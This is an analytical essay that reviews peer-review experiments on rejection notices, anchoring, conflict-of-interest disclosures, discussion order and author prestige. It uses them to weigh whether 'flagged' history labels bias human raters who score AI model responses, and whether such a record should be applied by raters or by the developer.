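Even a modest drop can matter when decisions are close. Stelmakh and colleagues point to data from ICML 2012, where papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to get in as papers with 2.33. With three reviewers, that is a difference of one point from one reviewer. (Papers with higher scores were presumably better too, so the missing point wouldn't account for the whole sixfold difference.)

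### Finding more faults in a disappointing paper

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a short summary from EASE, an association of science editors, describes a trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) that further supports the view. The researchers wrote two versions of a fictitious report on a medical trial that differed only in the main finding, which was positive in one and "no difference" in the other. They planted errors in both and sent one version to each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals.

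Reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. They gave the methods section a lower score in the no-difference version, 7.53 against 8.24, although the two methods sections were identical. Eighty percent recommended the no-difference version for publication, compared with 97% for the positive version.

Unlike a rejection label, a null result is part of the paper, and a reviewer could reasonably think it is less worth publishing. But that can't justify a lower score for the same methods or explain why the same errors were easier to find. Expectations seem the more likely cause, since reviewers who are pleased with a result have less reason to ask how the authors got it.

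The result counts against reading the lower scores as pure bias, because the errors were real and the reviewers who saw the null result did the better job of reviewing. Every reviewer saw either a positive or a null result, so the trial can't show whether the null result made reviewers more alert or the positive one made them less so. If a history label works the same way, some of the lower scores would be deserved. The view also needs sound work to lose points, and here only the methods scores suggest that it does.

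### Changing a score after seeing other people's

The participants in the resubmission trial were students, so it can't show whether experienced judges are affected too. The experiment that showed invented scores to medical school faculty is more useful for that. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report in *Social Influence among Experts* that 277 reviewers in this experiment scored 47 short research proposals on a scale from 1 to 8. Those in the main group then saw the invented scores as a range, such as 2–5, that was always entirely above or entirely below their own score.

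Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, almost always by a single point. In 30 control reviews, where people saw only their own score again and had the same chance to revise it, nobody changed anything. The invented scores must therefore have caused the changes.

The most expert reviewers, the tenth with the most citations, changed their scores 24% less often than the others. Attributing the invented scores to people in the reviewer's own discipline made no difference, which is surprising if reviewers were deferring to better-informed colleagues.

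The process was completely anonymous, so reviewers had little reason to fear embarrassment if they stood out. This weakens the suggestion that they were only trying to fit in, but doesn't rule it out, because some may still have thought it was their job to help the panel agree.

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 evaluators judged proposals for awards of up to $50,000. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. This seems to support the view, because it suggests that seeing lower scores influences evaluators more than seeing higher ones.

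The difference is smaller in a fairer comparison. Evaluators who start near the top of the scale have more room to lower their scores than to raise them, and can be shown only lower scores. The reverse is true near the bottom. When Lane and colleagues looked only at evaluators with middling scores, who could have been shown either lower or higher ones, the changes were −0.63 and +0.56. Comparing each evaluator with themselves across several proposals gave a larger gap, −0.91 against +0.51, but with much wider margins of error. So invented low scores clearly lead evaluators to lower their own, and they may have a somewhat stronger effect than high ones.

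Reviewers were also less likely to change a low first score than a high one. In the first experiment, they lowered very good first scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If a label led a reviewer to score harshly at first, the reviewer might therefore be less likely to raise the score later.

In the second experiment, evaluators also explained their decisions. One had given a proposal a 5, saw scores of 1–3 and lowered the score to 3, writing that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a factor that affects gut bacteria. About 85% of comments written after seeing lower scores concerned the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that low scores prompt people to look for weaknesses. Some evaluators probably did look again, but one who had simply deferred to the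 lower scores would also want a respectable reason, and the researchers asked for the reason on the same screen as the new score.

These reviewers had already formed their own view of the proposal, whereas the students in the resubmission trial learned of the rejection before they started reading. The reviewers also saw scores from several people who all seemed to disagree with them in the same direction, which is stronger pressure than a single notice of rejection. Those scores were for the proposal they were judging, so the experiment is better evidence about a label on a particular response than about a model's general record.

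### Weak points in the resubmission trial

Only 48 of the 133 reviewers in the resubmission trial had ever reviewed a paper before. Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying their result to senior reviewers, and the behaviour of the most highly cited medical faculty suggests they are right. But Stelmakh and colleagues also estimate that about 35% of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior, so the effect on novices matters even if senior reviewers behave differently. The participants were not careless. They wrote longer reviews than ordinary ICML reviewers did, although each had only one paper to review instead of up to six.

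The researchers later invited 52 of the participants to review for the real conference. Stelmakh (2020) reports in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* that 30% of these recruits' reviews exceeded the expectations of the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, compared with 14% of reviews from the main pool. The recruits were the best of the participants, so the result is weaker evidence about the others.

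A more serious problem is that the groups were small. The 133 reviewers were spread over 19 papers, which gives seven per paper, or three or four in each group. One unusually harsh student could noticeably change a paper's average. The permutation test allows for this when calculating the chance of a false alarm, but the researchers admit that their confidence intervals may be less accurate. Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overestimate effects, so the true drop may well be less than 0.78.

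Each participant reviewed one paper, so nobody could compare the same person's scores with and without a rejection notice. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, but by chance 43% of those who saw the notice had reviewed before, compared with 29% of the others. That difference isn't statistically significant, but if experienced reviewers are harsher, it would account for a little of the gap in scores.

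The trial was also too small to break the result down by paper quality. Stelmakh and colleagues note that earlier research found some biases to be strongest for borderline papers, where there are good arguments on both sides. The drop of 0.78 could be an average of two points for borderline papers and almost nothing for excellent and terrible ones, or it could equally be the same for all papers.

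Participants were competing for invitations and may have wanted to look rigorous, since a student who praises a paper that NeurIPS has rejected risks looking naive. Both groups had the same ambition, so ambition alone can't explain the difference between them, but it could have made the rejection notice affect participants more than it would affect someone with nothing to prove. The researchers removed the scores before choosing whom to invite, but that wouldn't have reduced the pressure to look rigorous unless participants expected it.

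The researchers chose whom to invite by the text of their reviews, and they picked 32 of the 68 reviewers who hadn't seen the notice but only 20 of the 65 who had. If the notice had made reviewers search more thoroughly for real faults, we would expect their reviews to be better. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p$ = 0.075), but it is weak evidence for deference or a harsher reading over a better search.

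The notice also didn't mention any changes the authors had made since the rejection. Some conferences that reveal past rejections let authors explain their revisions. Stelmakh and colleagues leave open how much an explanation would help.

### No replication so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the resubmission trial, with novices or with senior reviewers. Many researchers still believe in the effect. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences and asked them to rank five possible consequences of publishing rejected papers along with their reviews. Of these, 41% ranked bias against resubmissions first. Of the 411 people who explained why they sometimes avoid conferences that do this, 235 gave that bias as a reason. These answers show what authors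 fear, and Rao and colleagues cite the original trial as evidence that the bias exists.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's prominence affects peer review. Reviewers received a paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher, and the experiment varied which name they saw. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the famous name, 48% who saw no name and 65% who saw only the unknown name. Unlike most experiments on labels, this one had a neutral group, so it separates the penalty from the bonus. Compared with showing no name, showing the unknown name raised the share recommending rejection by 17 percentage points, and showing the famous name lowered it by 25. The early-career researcher had a thin record rather than a bad one, so a record of actual failure might have a larger effect. However, reviewers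 may react to status in ways that have nothing to do with past verdicts.

Effects look much smaller in the records of a real conference. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper but can often find out from a version posted online. Papers from more prestigious institutions scored higher, and the gap between the most and least prestigious was 0.06 to 0.19 points wider, on a scale from 0 to 10, when such a version existed. This extra advantage was concentrated among borderline papers. The researchers couldn't tell which reviewers had looked up the authors, so they may have underestimated the effect of knowing who wrote a paper. They also had five AI models review the same papers with different descriptions of the author, and four of the models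 gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the most eminent author than for the least.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, reached a different conclusion about earlier years of the same conference. They found that authors from less prestigious institutions did slightly worse with borderline papers, but the disadvantage arose in the area chairs' final decisions, not in the reviewers' scores. It was 3.4 percentage points when authors had posted the paper online before the decision and 0.2 when they hadn't. Area chairs must choose between papers with nearly equal scores, so perhaps they rely more on whatever else they know. Neither study looked at past rejections, and both compared different papers, so better work could explain some of the advantage.

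Social cues don't always sway judges. Stelmakh describes a much larger trial at ICML 2020, with about 1,500 papers and 2,000 reviewers, which tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion influences the outcome. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to begin for some papers and the most negative for others. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, these reviewers had already written their reviews, and they heard arguments from both sides.

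The broadest comparison is Boudreau's review of 52 published experiments in working peer-review systems, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026). He concludes that changes to peer review often alter how reviewers behave but have little effect on their judgements of the work. This is a reason to expect any label effect to be small. He excludes studies outside working review systems, which probably rules out the resubmission trial. He also makes exceptions for changes to who does the reviewing and to which information stands out. A notice of rejection on a paper's first page falls under the second exception.

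## The view that raters judge mainly what is in front of them

The response itself gives a rater better evidence than a label does, even if she believes the label. A model's record helps predict whether its answer about bread dough will be good. But once a competent rater has the answer, she can check the water temperature herself, and knowing about an error the model made last week adds little. She may start with low expectations, but the label has lost most of its influence by the time she has read the whole answer and picks a score.

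In the anchoring formula, this means that $w$, the strength of the pull, shrinks towards zero as the judge learns more about the work. The view allows for many kinds of bias, as long as direct evidence outweighs a label when both are available. Some older findings fit the view. False information about pupils had almost no effect on teachers who had known them for a few weeks, and in the failed replications of the Hannah experiment, people dropped the stereotype once they knew more about her. The view also implies that a label could still sway raters who can't judge a response themselves, such as a layperson scoring an answer about tax law.

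Its main support comes from three trials in peer review that looked for an outside influence on reviewers and didn't find one.

### The frozen figure

At many conferences, authors can reply to their reviewers, but few reviewers then change their scores. At NeurIPS 2016, for example, only about 10% of reviews changed in score. Liu and colleagues suspected that reviewers were anchored to their first scores, but weak replies from authors would also leave scores unchanged. To tell the two explanations apart, they needed a correction so clear that a reviewer who wasn't anchored would have no reason to keep a low score.

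They recruited 108 computer science researchers, nearly all of them PhD students, for individual half-hour video calls. Everyone reviewed the same invented paper as if for a large AI conference, believing the study was about animated figures. For the 54 people in the control group, an animated chart showed the paper's method raising a result from 2.21 to 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 54 saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the result rose only to 2.23.

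The review form had reviewers comment on the animated figures, or write "N/A" if they hadn't seen any. When reviewers in the second group wrote "N/A", the experimenter acted surprised, secretly replaced the frozen chart with the working one and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the stronger result and could change any part of their review.

| Score | Frozen chart | After the correction | Control group | Probability that a control score is higher, before | The same, after (95% interval) |
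|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.59 | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.61) |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.59) |

The evaluation score covers how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions, so the chart should affect this score most. It was clearly lower with the frozen chart ($p$ = 0.0096), while the evidence for a lower overall score was weaker ($p$ = 0.058). After the correction, reviewers who had first seen the frozen chart gave scores much like those of the control group, who had seen the working chart from the start, and neither score differed significantly between the groups ($p$ = 0.61 for both).

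### Why nobody was to blame for the low result

In an ordinary review, a score that stays low after a correction may reflect anchoring or a penalty for the original mistake, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Liu and colleagues call this the "author mistake" confounder. They removed it by presenting the weak result as a technical fault, which gave reviewers no reason to penalize the authors. The corrected paper was also identical to the control group's, so a difference in quality couldn't explain any remaining gap in scores.

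This made the trial a much cleaner test of anchoring but a less useful test of history labels. A label such as "Model recently flagged for inaccuracy" describes mistakes the model supposedly made, and raters may apply a stricter standard because of them. The trial's design deliberately prevented this. Its reviewers also had no earlier verdict from someone else to defer to. The result is therefore evidence against only one way a label could lower scores, in which a rater starts too low and adjusts too little.

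### What the trial could have missed

Even as a test of anchoring, the trial was small. After the correction, the interval for the gap in overall scores extends to 0.61, above the 0.59 measured before it, so comparing the two groups can't rule out a remaining gap as large as the original. The gap almost certainly shrank, though, because reviewers in the frozen-chart group raised their overall scores by 0.39 points on average. The evaluation scores are more informative, since their interval stops at 0.59, below the original estimate of 0.64, and the frozen-chart group's average after the correction was slightly above the control group's.

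If the scores are roughly normal, a probability of 0.61 corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.4, so the trial could have missed a penalty as large as the 0.29 estimated in the resubmission trial or the 0.36 from the research on grading bias. Its result makes very large anchoring effects unlikely, but the reported effects are smaller.

In the anchoring formula, an anchor of 5.52, an unanchored score of 6.04 and a final score of 5.91 give a $w$ of about 0.25 for the overall scores, not far below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune. For the evaluation scores, $w$ is slightly below zero. Neither estimate is precise. The frozen chart lowered the first scores so little that even strong anchoring, with a $w$ of 0.36, would have left the overall scores only 0.19 points below the control group's, and 54 people per group are far too few to detect that difference reliably.

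Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, nine by one point and six by two. This is weak evidence of stubbornness, because those changes added 21 of the 28 points the whole group needed to reach the control average. Twenty-two reviewers changed their evaluation score.

Liu and colleagues also compared reviewers by confidence. Among those who felt at least fairly confident, 41 in each group, the average overall score was 6.00 both after the correction and in the control group. Among the 13 less confident reviewers in each group, it was 5.62 after the correction and 6.15 in the control group. This difference would fit the idea that competence protects people from anchoring, but with 13 people per group it could easily be chance. Junior PhD students showed no sign of anchoring more than senior ones, which is weak evidence against attributing the resubmission result to inexperience.

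### Telling reviewers about conflicts of interest

The second trial came closer to testing a label, because some reviewers received potentially unflattering information about the authors before writing their reviews. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 real submissions at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where reviewers don't learn the authors' names. For each paper, software emailed the authors' declaration of financial interests to some reviewers and not to others. The main comparison used the 888 papers with at least one review from each group.

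Reviewers who received the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For the 319 papers whose authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who knew about it gave slightly higher scores, if anything, averaging 2.96 against 2.85. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26. A drop of 0.05 points would be a $d$ of about −0.04, less than a third of the effect of the chatbot warning banner. This trial, unlike the one with the frozen chart, was large enough to rule out even small penalties.

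Most reviewers had noticed the declarations, and 78% of those who answered a follow-up survey remembered seeing them. They also said that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them. John and colleagues asked each reviewer what score they would have given in the other group, after showing those who hadn't received the declaration what it said. The average answer was 2.67, while the actual scores averaged 2.69. (Some people may simply have repeated their original score.)

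However, the declarations often gave reviewers little reason for concern. Reviewers of papers with a declared conflict rated their agreement that the authors had significant conflicts of interest at 2.11 on average, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A government grant could count as a conflict, and only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict involved commercial funding. For those 115, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.30, so a modest penalty remains possible.

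A conflict of interest also gives authors a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't mean anyone has found fault with their work. The journal gave reviewers no advice on how to use the information. John and colleagues point out that a reviewer might recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask another expert, and that there is no agreement on which is right. A rater who reads "flagged for inaccuracy" at least knows to look for inaccuracies.

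Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. Clinicians read short invented abstracts with different declarations, and usually rated the research as less credible when the authors declared a conflict of interest. But in the one study that showed each person a single abstract, the declaration made no difference. Those readers also had little to judge except the label, so the lack of other material may not explain the lower ratings in the other studies, as the view would suggest. John and colleagues suggest that declarations stand out more when people see several in a row, and that clinicians who know they are in a study may give the answer they think is expected. Raters often score many responses in one sitting. If only some of those responses carry labels, their situation may be closer to that of the clinicians who compared abstracts than to that of journal reviewers with one paper.

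### Who speaks first in a discussion

In the third trial, at ICML 2020, the organisers influenced who opened the discussion of each paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, used 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. According to the journal version (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023), 2,797 reviewers took part in the discussions.

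The organisers asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to begin, and later asked the other one to contribute. Many reviewers skip these discussions, so inviting only one side could have changed who took part as well as who spoke first. Reviewers didn't always comply, but the requests had a large effect on who opened the discussion. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened had given the paper an average of 4.03 when the organisers wanted a positive opening and 2.76 when they wanted a negative one.

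Of the papers with a positive opening, 21% were successful, compared with 25% in the other group. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the positive group should have done better. The difference between the groups could be chance ($p$ = 0.12), and its confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher for the positive group. Average scores rose by 0.01 points in both groups.

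This is good evidence that the order of opinions hardly matters, but it doesn't show that reviewers ignore each other's opinions. They could already read one another's reviews when the discussion opened, so the first message added little new information. Their scores did converge, with the spread for each paper shrinking by about a fifth whoever spoke first. The trial is most relevant to raters who see a label after recording a score, because those who see it first haven't yet formed an opinion that could limit its influence.

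### Boudreau's 52 experiments

Boudreau's claim that changes to peer review affect behaviour more than judgement is based largely on experiments with money, deadlines and training. In one, a $250 payment raised the share of invitations that led to a finished review by 7.6 percentage points. In another, payments and shorter deadlines cut the typical review time by roughly a quarter or more. Neither experiment measurably changed what reviewers thought of the papers. Training also made little difference. On average, editors rated new reviewers' reports about 3.5 out of 5 with mentoring and 3.4 without.

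These results support the general claim, but they are a weak test of labels. A deadline gives a reviewer no information about the paper, so she has no reason to change her opinion of it. Experiments that gave reviewers new information or withheld it are more relevant, and their results are much less favourable to the view. The conflict-of-interest trial supports it, but the experiment with a Nobel laureate's name goes strongly against it. So do other trials that hid or revealed authors' names, including one in which hiding them roughly halved the odds of a recommendation to reject. Boudreau himself writes that the existence of such effects "is not in serious doubt".

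The experiments with invented scores are also evidence against this view, although Boudreau counts them as support for his claim. He treats the changes in reviewers' scores as changes in behaviour, because the invented scores contained no information about the proposals and didn't help reviewers judge them better. That makes sense if the question is whether a reform improves peer review. For preference data, though, the recorded score matters, not the rater's private opinion of the response, and by that standard these experiments found a large effect on judgement.

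The selection of studies also introduces a slight bias. Boudreau's list of 52 includes the trial with the frozen chart, which had a null result on anchoring, even though it took place at a mock conference. The list omits the resubmission trial, which is the closest positive result on history labels.

Two of his other conclusions are more useful for predicting when labels would matter. The first is that judgements depend heavily on who makes them. In one experiment, small random differences in how closely reviewers' expertise matched a grant proposal changed scores by nearly a point. If ratings of AI responses work similarly, assigning raters who know the subject could matter more than hiding a label from them.

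He also concludes that reviewers agree more about which submissions are poor than about how to rank the good ones. At one conference, scores from two separate sets of reviewers correlated at about 0.45 for lower-rated submissions and 0.19 for higher-rated ones. He cautions that the scoring scales may partly explain the difference. If the pattern is real, though, a label can do little to lower the score of an obviously bad response, and can do more where competent raters could reasonably disagree.

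### Corrected mistakes and unexplained rejections

People who expect labels to lower scores have a good reply to the trial with the frozen chart. Its reviewers knew why they had given a low score and then learned that the reason was false, so they had nothing left to justify the score. But a reviewer who reads that NeurIPS rejected a paper doesn't know why. She can read every page, find nothing seriously wrong and still wonder whether the earlier reviewers noticed something she missed, especially if she is a novice who knows that she misses things.

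This could explain why the two trials had different results, and it fits the other experiments fairly well. The invented scores came without reasons, and they influenced people. The conflict-of-interest declarations contained no verdict to explain. At ICML, reviewers could read the reasons behind each other's scores regardless of who spoke first, so the order gave them nothing more to wonder about.

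Still, a pattern like this is easy to find afterwards in a few experiments that differ in many other ways. For instance, reviewers who saw the frozen chart were revising their own scores, and people may find it easier to overrule themselves than to overrule a leading conference. None of these trials compared an unexplained rejection with an explained one while keeping everything else the same.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Reviewers who saw the rejection notice gave the higher score in 42% of comparisons, so those who didn't see it gave the higher score in 58%. That falls within the interval from the trial with the frozen chart, 0.40 to 0.61, so the two results would be compatible even if corrected mistakes and unexplained rejections had the same effect.

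The wheel of fortune result is harder to explain this way. Participants had no reason to trust the wheel's number, and it influenced them anyway, so removing the reason for an anchor doesn't always remove its effect. But the reviewers could also reread the paper, so the null result may depend both on the false reason disappearing and on having the work to judge.

The view that raters judge mainly what is in front of them is much more plausible when they can check whether a label's criticism applies. If the label reads "flagged for wrong dates" and the response contains three dates, a rater can look them up and, if they are right, ignore the label. If the label reads "rejected by an expert" and the response is about tax law, a layperson can read the response but has no similar way to rule out a problem.

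## The view that a bad record is evidence a rater may use

If a layperson scoring an answer about tax law learns that the model often gets tax questions wrong, she has good reason to think the answer is worse than it looks. On this view, her lower score isn't a bias. If flagged models do produce worse responses, a rater who can't check everything will score more accurately if she expects them to be worse.

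People who hold this view can accept that labels lower scores but dispute that the drop must be a fault in the ratings. Whether it is a fault depends on how large the drop should be.

### How far a record should move a score

Suppose that responses from ordinary models have an average quality of 5 on the 1-to-7 scale, and responses from flagged models average one point lower. In both groups, quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, so about one in six responses from flagged models is still better than the ordinary average. A rater who reads a response forms an impression of its quality, $x$, which is right on average but has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If quality and error are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives her best estimate as

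$$\hat{q} = x + w(m - x), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

where $m$ is the average for the model's group and the 1 is the variance of quality within a group. This has the same form as the anchoring formula, with the group average as the anchor. But an anchor can pull too hard or on no grounds at all, whereas here $w$ depends only on how well the rater can judge the response.

With a rater error of 1 point, $w$ is 0.5, so a response that strikes her as a 5 should get a 5 if it comes from an ordinary model and a 4.5 if it comes from a flagged one. With an error of 0.33 points, the label should lower her estimate by only about 0.1 points. If she is close to guessing, with an error of 2 points, it should lower it by 0.8.

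Ignoring the record also biases scores. A rater with an error of 1 point who treats a flagged model as ordinary will overrate its responses by half a point on average.

These figures compare a flagged model with an ordinary one, but a rater who sees no label doesn't know which kind she is rating. If few models are flagged, she'll expect roughly the ordinary average, and the figures hardly change. If half are flagged, she'll expect a score about halfway between the two averages, and the label should lower her score by only about half as much.

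The example also gives a way to tell sensible use of a record from bias. If raters use the label rationally, it affects their scores less as responses become easier to check, whereas the effect of a bias may not shrink. A rater with a reliable reference answer should almost ignore the label, and so should a rater scoring clarity, because she can judge it from the response alone. The resubmission trial therefore looks more like bias, because the rejection notice lowered clarity scores almost as much as quality scores.

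To use a record properly, a rater also has to know how much worse flagged models are, and the label "Model recently flagged for inaccuracy" doesn't include that information. If she guesses two points when the true gap is one, she'll take off a full point instead of half a point, and her score will be too low even though her reasoning is sound.

### Conferences that asked about past rejections

Several large conferences have required authors to reveal that another venue had rejected their paper. The 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had the strictest requirement. Its programme chair explains in a report that many authors took papers from one conference to the next without addressing any of the reviewers' comments. AISTATS (2017), a conference on AI and statistics, had already asked authors who had sent their paper to NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a letter of revision,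 and it used software to find those who did not disclose the earlier submission. NeurIPS (2020) extended the requirement to rejections by any peer-reviewed venue in the past 12 months. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the next year's programme chairs, write in *NeurIPS 2021* that they kept the requirement to discourage resubmissions without substantial changes.

The conferences differed most in who saw the information:

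| Conference | What authors provided | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| AISTATS 2017 | Number of the earlier NIPS paper and a one-page letter of revision | Reviewers, who also had access to the old reviews |
| EMNLP 2019 (language processing) | Past submissions and changes, if they wished | Senior committee members only |
| IJCAI 2020 | The old version, the old reviews and a letter explaining the changes | Reviewers, from the start |
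| NeurIPS 2020 | Any rejection in the past year and a summary of changes | Area chairs, who could tell reviewers during the discussion |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Any past rejection and a description of improvements | Reviewers and area chairs, for a random subset of papers |

The AISTATS entry is based on the call for papers. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement at AISTATS, in which authors chose whether to disclose and only senior committee members saw the old reviews, after the first round of reviewing. They also mention that ICFP, a functional programming conference, let authors upload old reviews but dropped the option in 2020 because nobody had used it. Authors evidently didn't expect disclosure to help them.

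Most of the organisers' reasons have no counterpart in rating AI responses. For example, making authors revise a paper before resubmitting it improves the paper, but showing a rater a label can't improve a response that already exists. One reason that carries over better is that old reviews, like a flag with a stated reason, point to particular problems to look for. IJCAI's chair told reviewers that they could use the old reviews to check whether authors had dealt with the comments, but could still reject a paper whose authors had dealt with all of them.

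Journal editors are more divided. Cals, Mallen and colleagues (2013), in *Should Authors Submit Previous Peer-Review Reports When Submitting Research Papers?*, surveyed general medical journals and got replies from 51. Of the editors who answered the question, 45% wanted authors to say whether a paper had been submitted elsewhere before, 24% didn't, and 31% were undecided. Only 31% wanted to know where. Editors hoped old reviews would save work and raise problems new reviewers had missed, but feared they would make reviewers lazy and deny the paper a fresh start. The editors were asked about earlier submissions, not specifically about rejections, and an editor who wants the information may not want her reviewers to have it.

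### How much a rejection reveals

Critics of the IJCAI rule argued that bad reviewers at one conference would now hurt a paper's chances at the next. The chair read the reviews and discussions of 200 to 300 papers and mostly saw the opposite. Reviewers were often impressed that authors had responded to earlier criticism. IJCAI accepted 15.8% of declared resubmissions and 10.7% of other papers.

The two groups contained different papers, so this doesn't show that reviewers were unbiased. Authors registered 6,814 abstracts but submitted only 5,147 papers, and the chair suspects that many whose papers had been rejected held back because they had no time to address the comments. The papers that were resubmitted had probably improved. Still, the figures count against assuming that a past rejection marks a weaker paper, since an IJCAI reviewer who expected less of resubmissions would have been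 wrong on average. A past flag may likewise be a poor guide to a model that its developer has since retrained.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention the 2019 learning theory conference COLT, where some authors had submitted the same paper to a second conference, STOC. COLT's reviewers received the STOC reviews, and the organisers saw no sign of bias, though this wasn't a randomised experiment either. The random subset at NeurIPS 2021 should have provided a far larger test than the trial with novices, but its organisers don't seem to have published the result.

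NeurIPS 2021 measured how reliable a rejection is by having two independent committees review some of the same papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers. So a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 50% for a paper that the first committee accepted.

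A reviewer who knew nothing about a paper's past would put its chance of acceptance at 23%. Learning that it had been rejected should lower that estimate to 15%, a real but modest drop, even though a rejection of the same text is the most informative kind of history. The NeurIPS organisers advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, since there was "a real possibility" that it reflected the process more than the paper.

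### Counting the same record five times

Now suppose that the record is accurate, and that five raters with independent errors of 1 point each use it exactly as they should. Each of them lowers her score by 0.5 points, so their average is also 0.5 points lower. But the developer now has five impressions of the response instead of one. Averaging them cuts the variance of the error from 1 to 0.2, and the weight on the record should fall accordingly:

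$$w_5 = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.17$$

If the response strikes the five raters as a 5 on average, the best estimate for a flagged model is therefore about 4.83, but the average of their scores is 4.5. Averaging the ratings tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the flag, which all five raters have factored into their scores.

The loss of accuracy can be large enough that ignoring the record would be better. Using the record reduces a single rater's typical error from 1 point to 0.71. With five raters, however, the average of scores that include the record has a typical error of 0.55 points, compared with 0.45 for the average of their plain impressions. Applying the record once, to the average of the plain impressions, reduces the error to 0.41. With three raters, which is also how many scores Wang and colleagues kept for each item, averaging scores that include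 the record is exactly as accurate as averaging plain impressions.

This calculation assumes that raters make different mistakes. If a false claim sounds plausible, all five may miss it, and their ratings then contain much less information than five independent ratings would. If raters share half the variance of their errors, the pooled evidence justifies a shift of about 0.38 points, and raters who use the record again do better than raters who report plain impressions. Applying the record once is still slightly better than either.

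So even when the record is informative, it seems better for raters to score without it and for the developer to add it afterwards. The developer can measure how much worse flagged models are, while a rater has to guess. If the flag turns out to be a mistake, the developer can also remove its effect by recalculating. If raters have already lowered their scores because of the record, nobody knows how much each of them took off.

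NeurIPS used something close to this order in 2020. According to its FAQ for authors (NeurIPS, 2020), area chairs could see a declared rejection only after the early-reject phase. If they thought it relevant, they could share it with reviewers during the discussion, after reviewers had written their own assessments. Authors didn't have to hand over the old reviews. But if an area chair told all the reviewers and each lowered their score, one rejection would again count against the paper several times.

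A similar problem can arise if developers use labelled ratings to update the record. Suppose a flagged model improves until its responses average 5, but raters with an error of 1 point still expect a 4. Their scores will average 4.5. If that becomes the new record, the next round will average 4.75, and the one after that about 4.88. The penalty fades, but meanwhile the model still gets lower scores for a fault that its developer has already fixed. The penalty fades more slowly for responses that are hard to check. With a rater error of 2 points, only a fifth of the gap closes in each round.

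### A warning about false answers

The Bayesian example treats a rater's error as fixed. A label might also reduce the error by making her read more carefully, and one experiment suggests that a warning can do this. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers to general-knowledge questions. They had ChatGPT write three answers to each question: one correct, one with subtle inventions (a "minor hallucination") and one with blatant inventions. For one question, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to pale violet and the blatant version changed it to neon green.

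Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer saying that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The others saw the same answers without the warning.

| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | With warning | p-value |
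|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.026 |
| Blatant inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left ratings of correct ones almost unchanged. Based on a calculation from the reported test statistics, ratings of correct answers are unlikely to have dropped by more than about 0.08 points. The average gap between ratings of correct and subtly false answers grew by about a quarter, from 0.69 to 0.87 points. Since reward models learn from differences between responses, ratings like these would probably make better training data, even though the overall average rating fell from 3.28 to 3.14.

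A search for faults would produce this pattern, because a correct answer has none. People may also have already been confident about the correct answers and so given the warning little weight there. Both explanations favour the view.

Even with the warning, participants missed many of the inventions. The share of subtle ones they rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, still below the 40% that random ticking would produce, and the share of blatant ones rose from 48% to 57%. Participants also clicked "dislike" more often on false answers when they saw the warning, but they didn't click "like" significantly less, so a developer who collected only likes would hardly have noticed the warning's effect.

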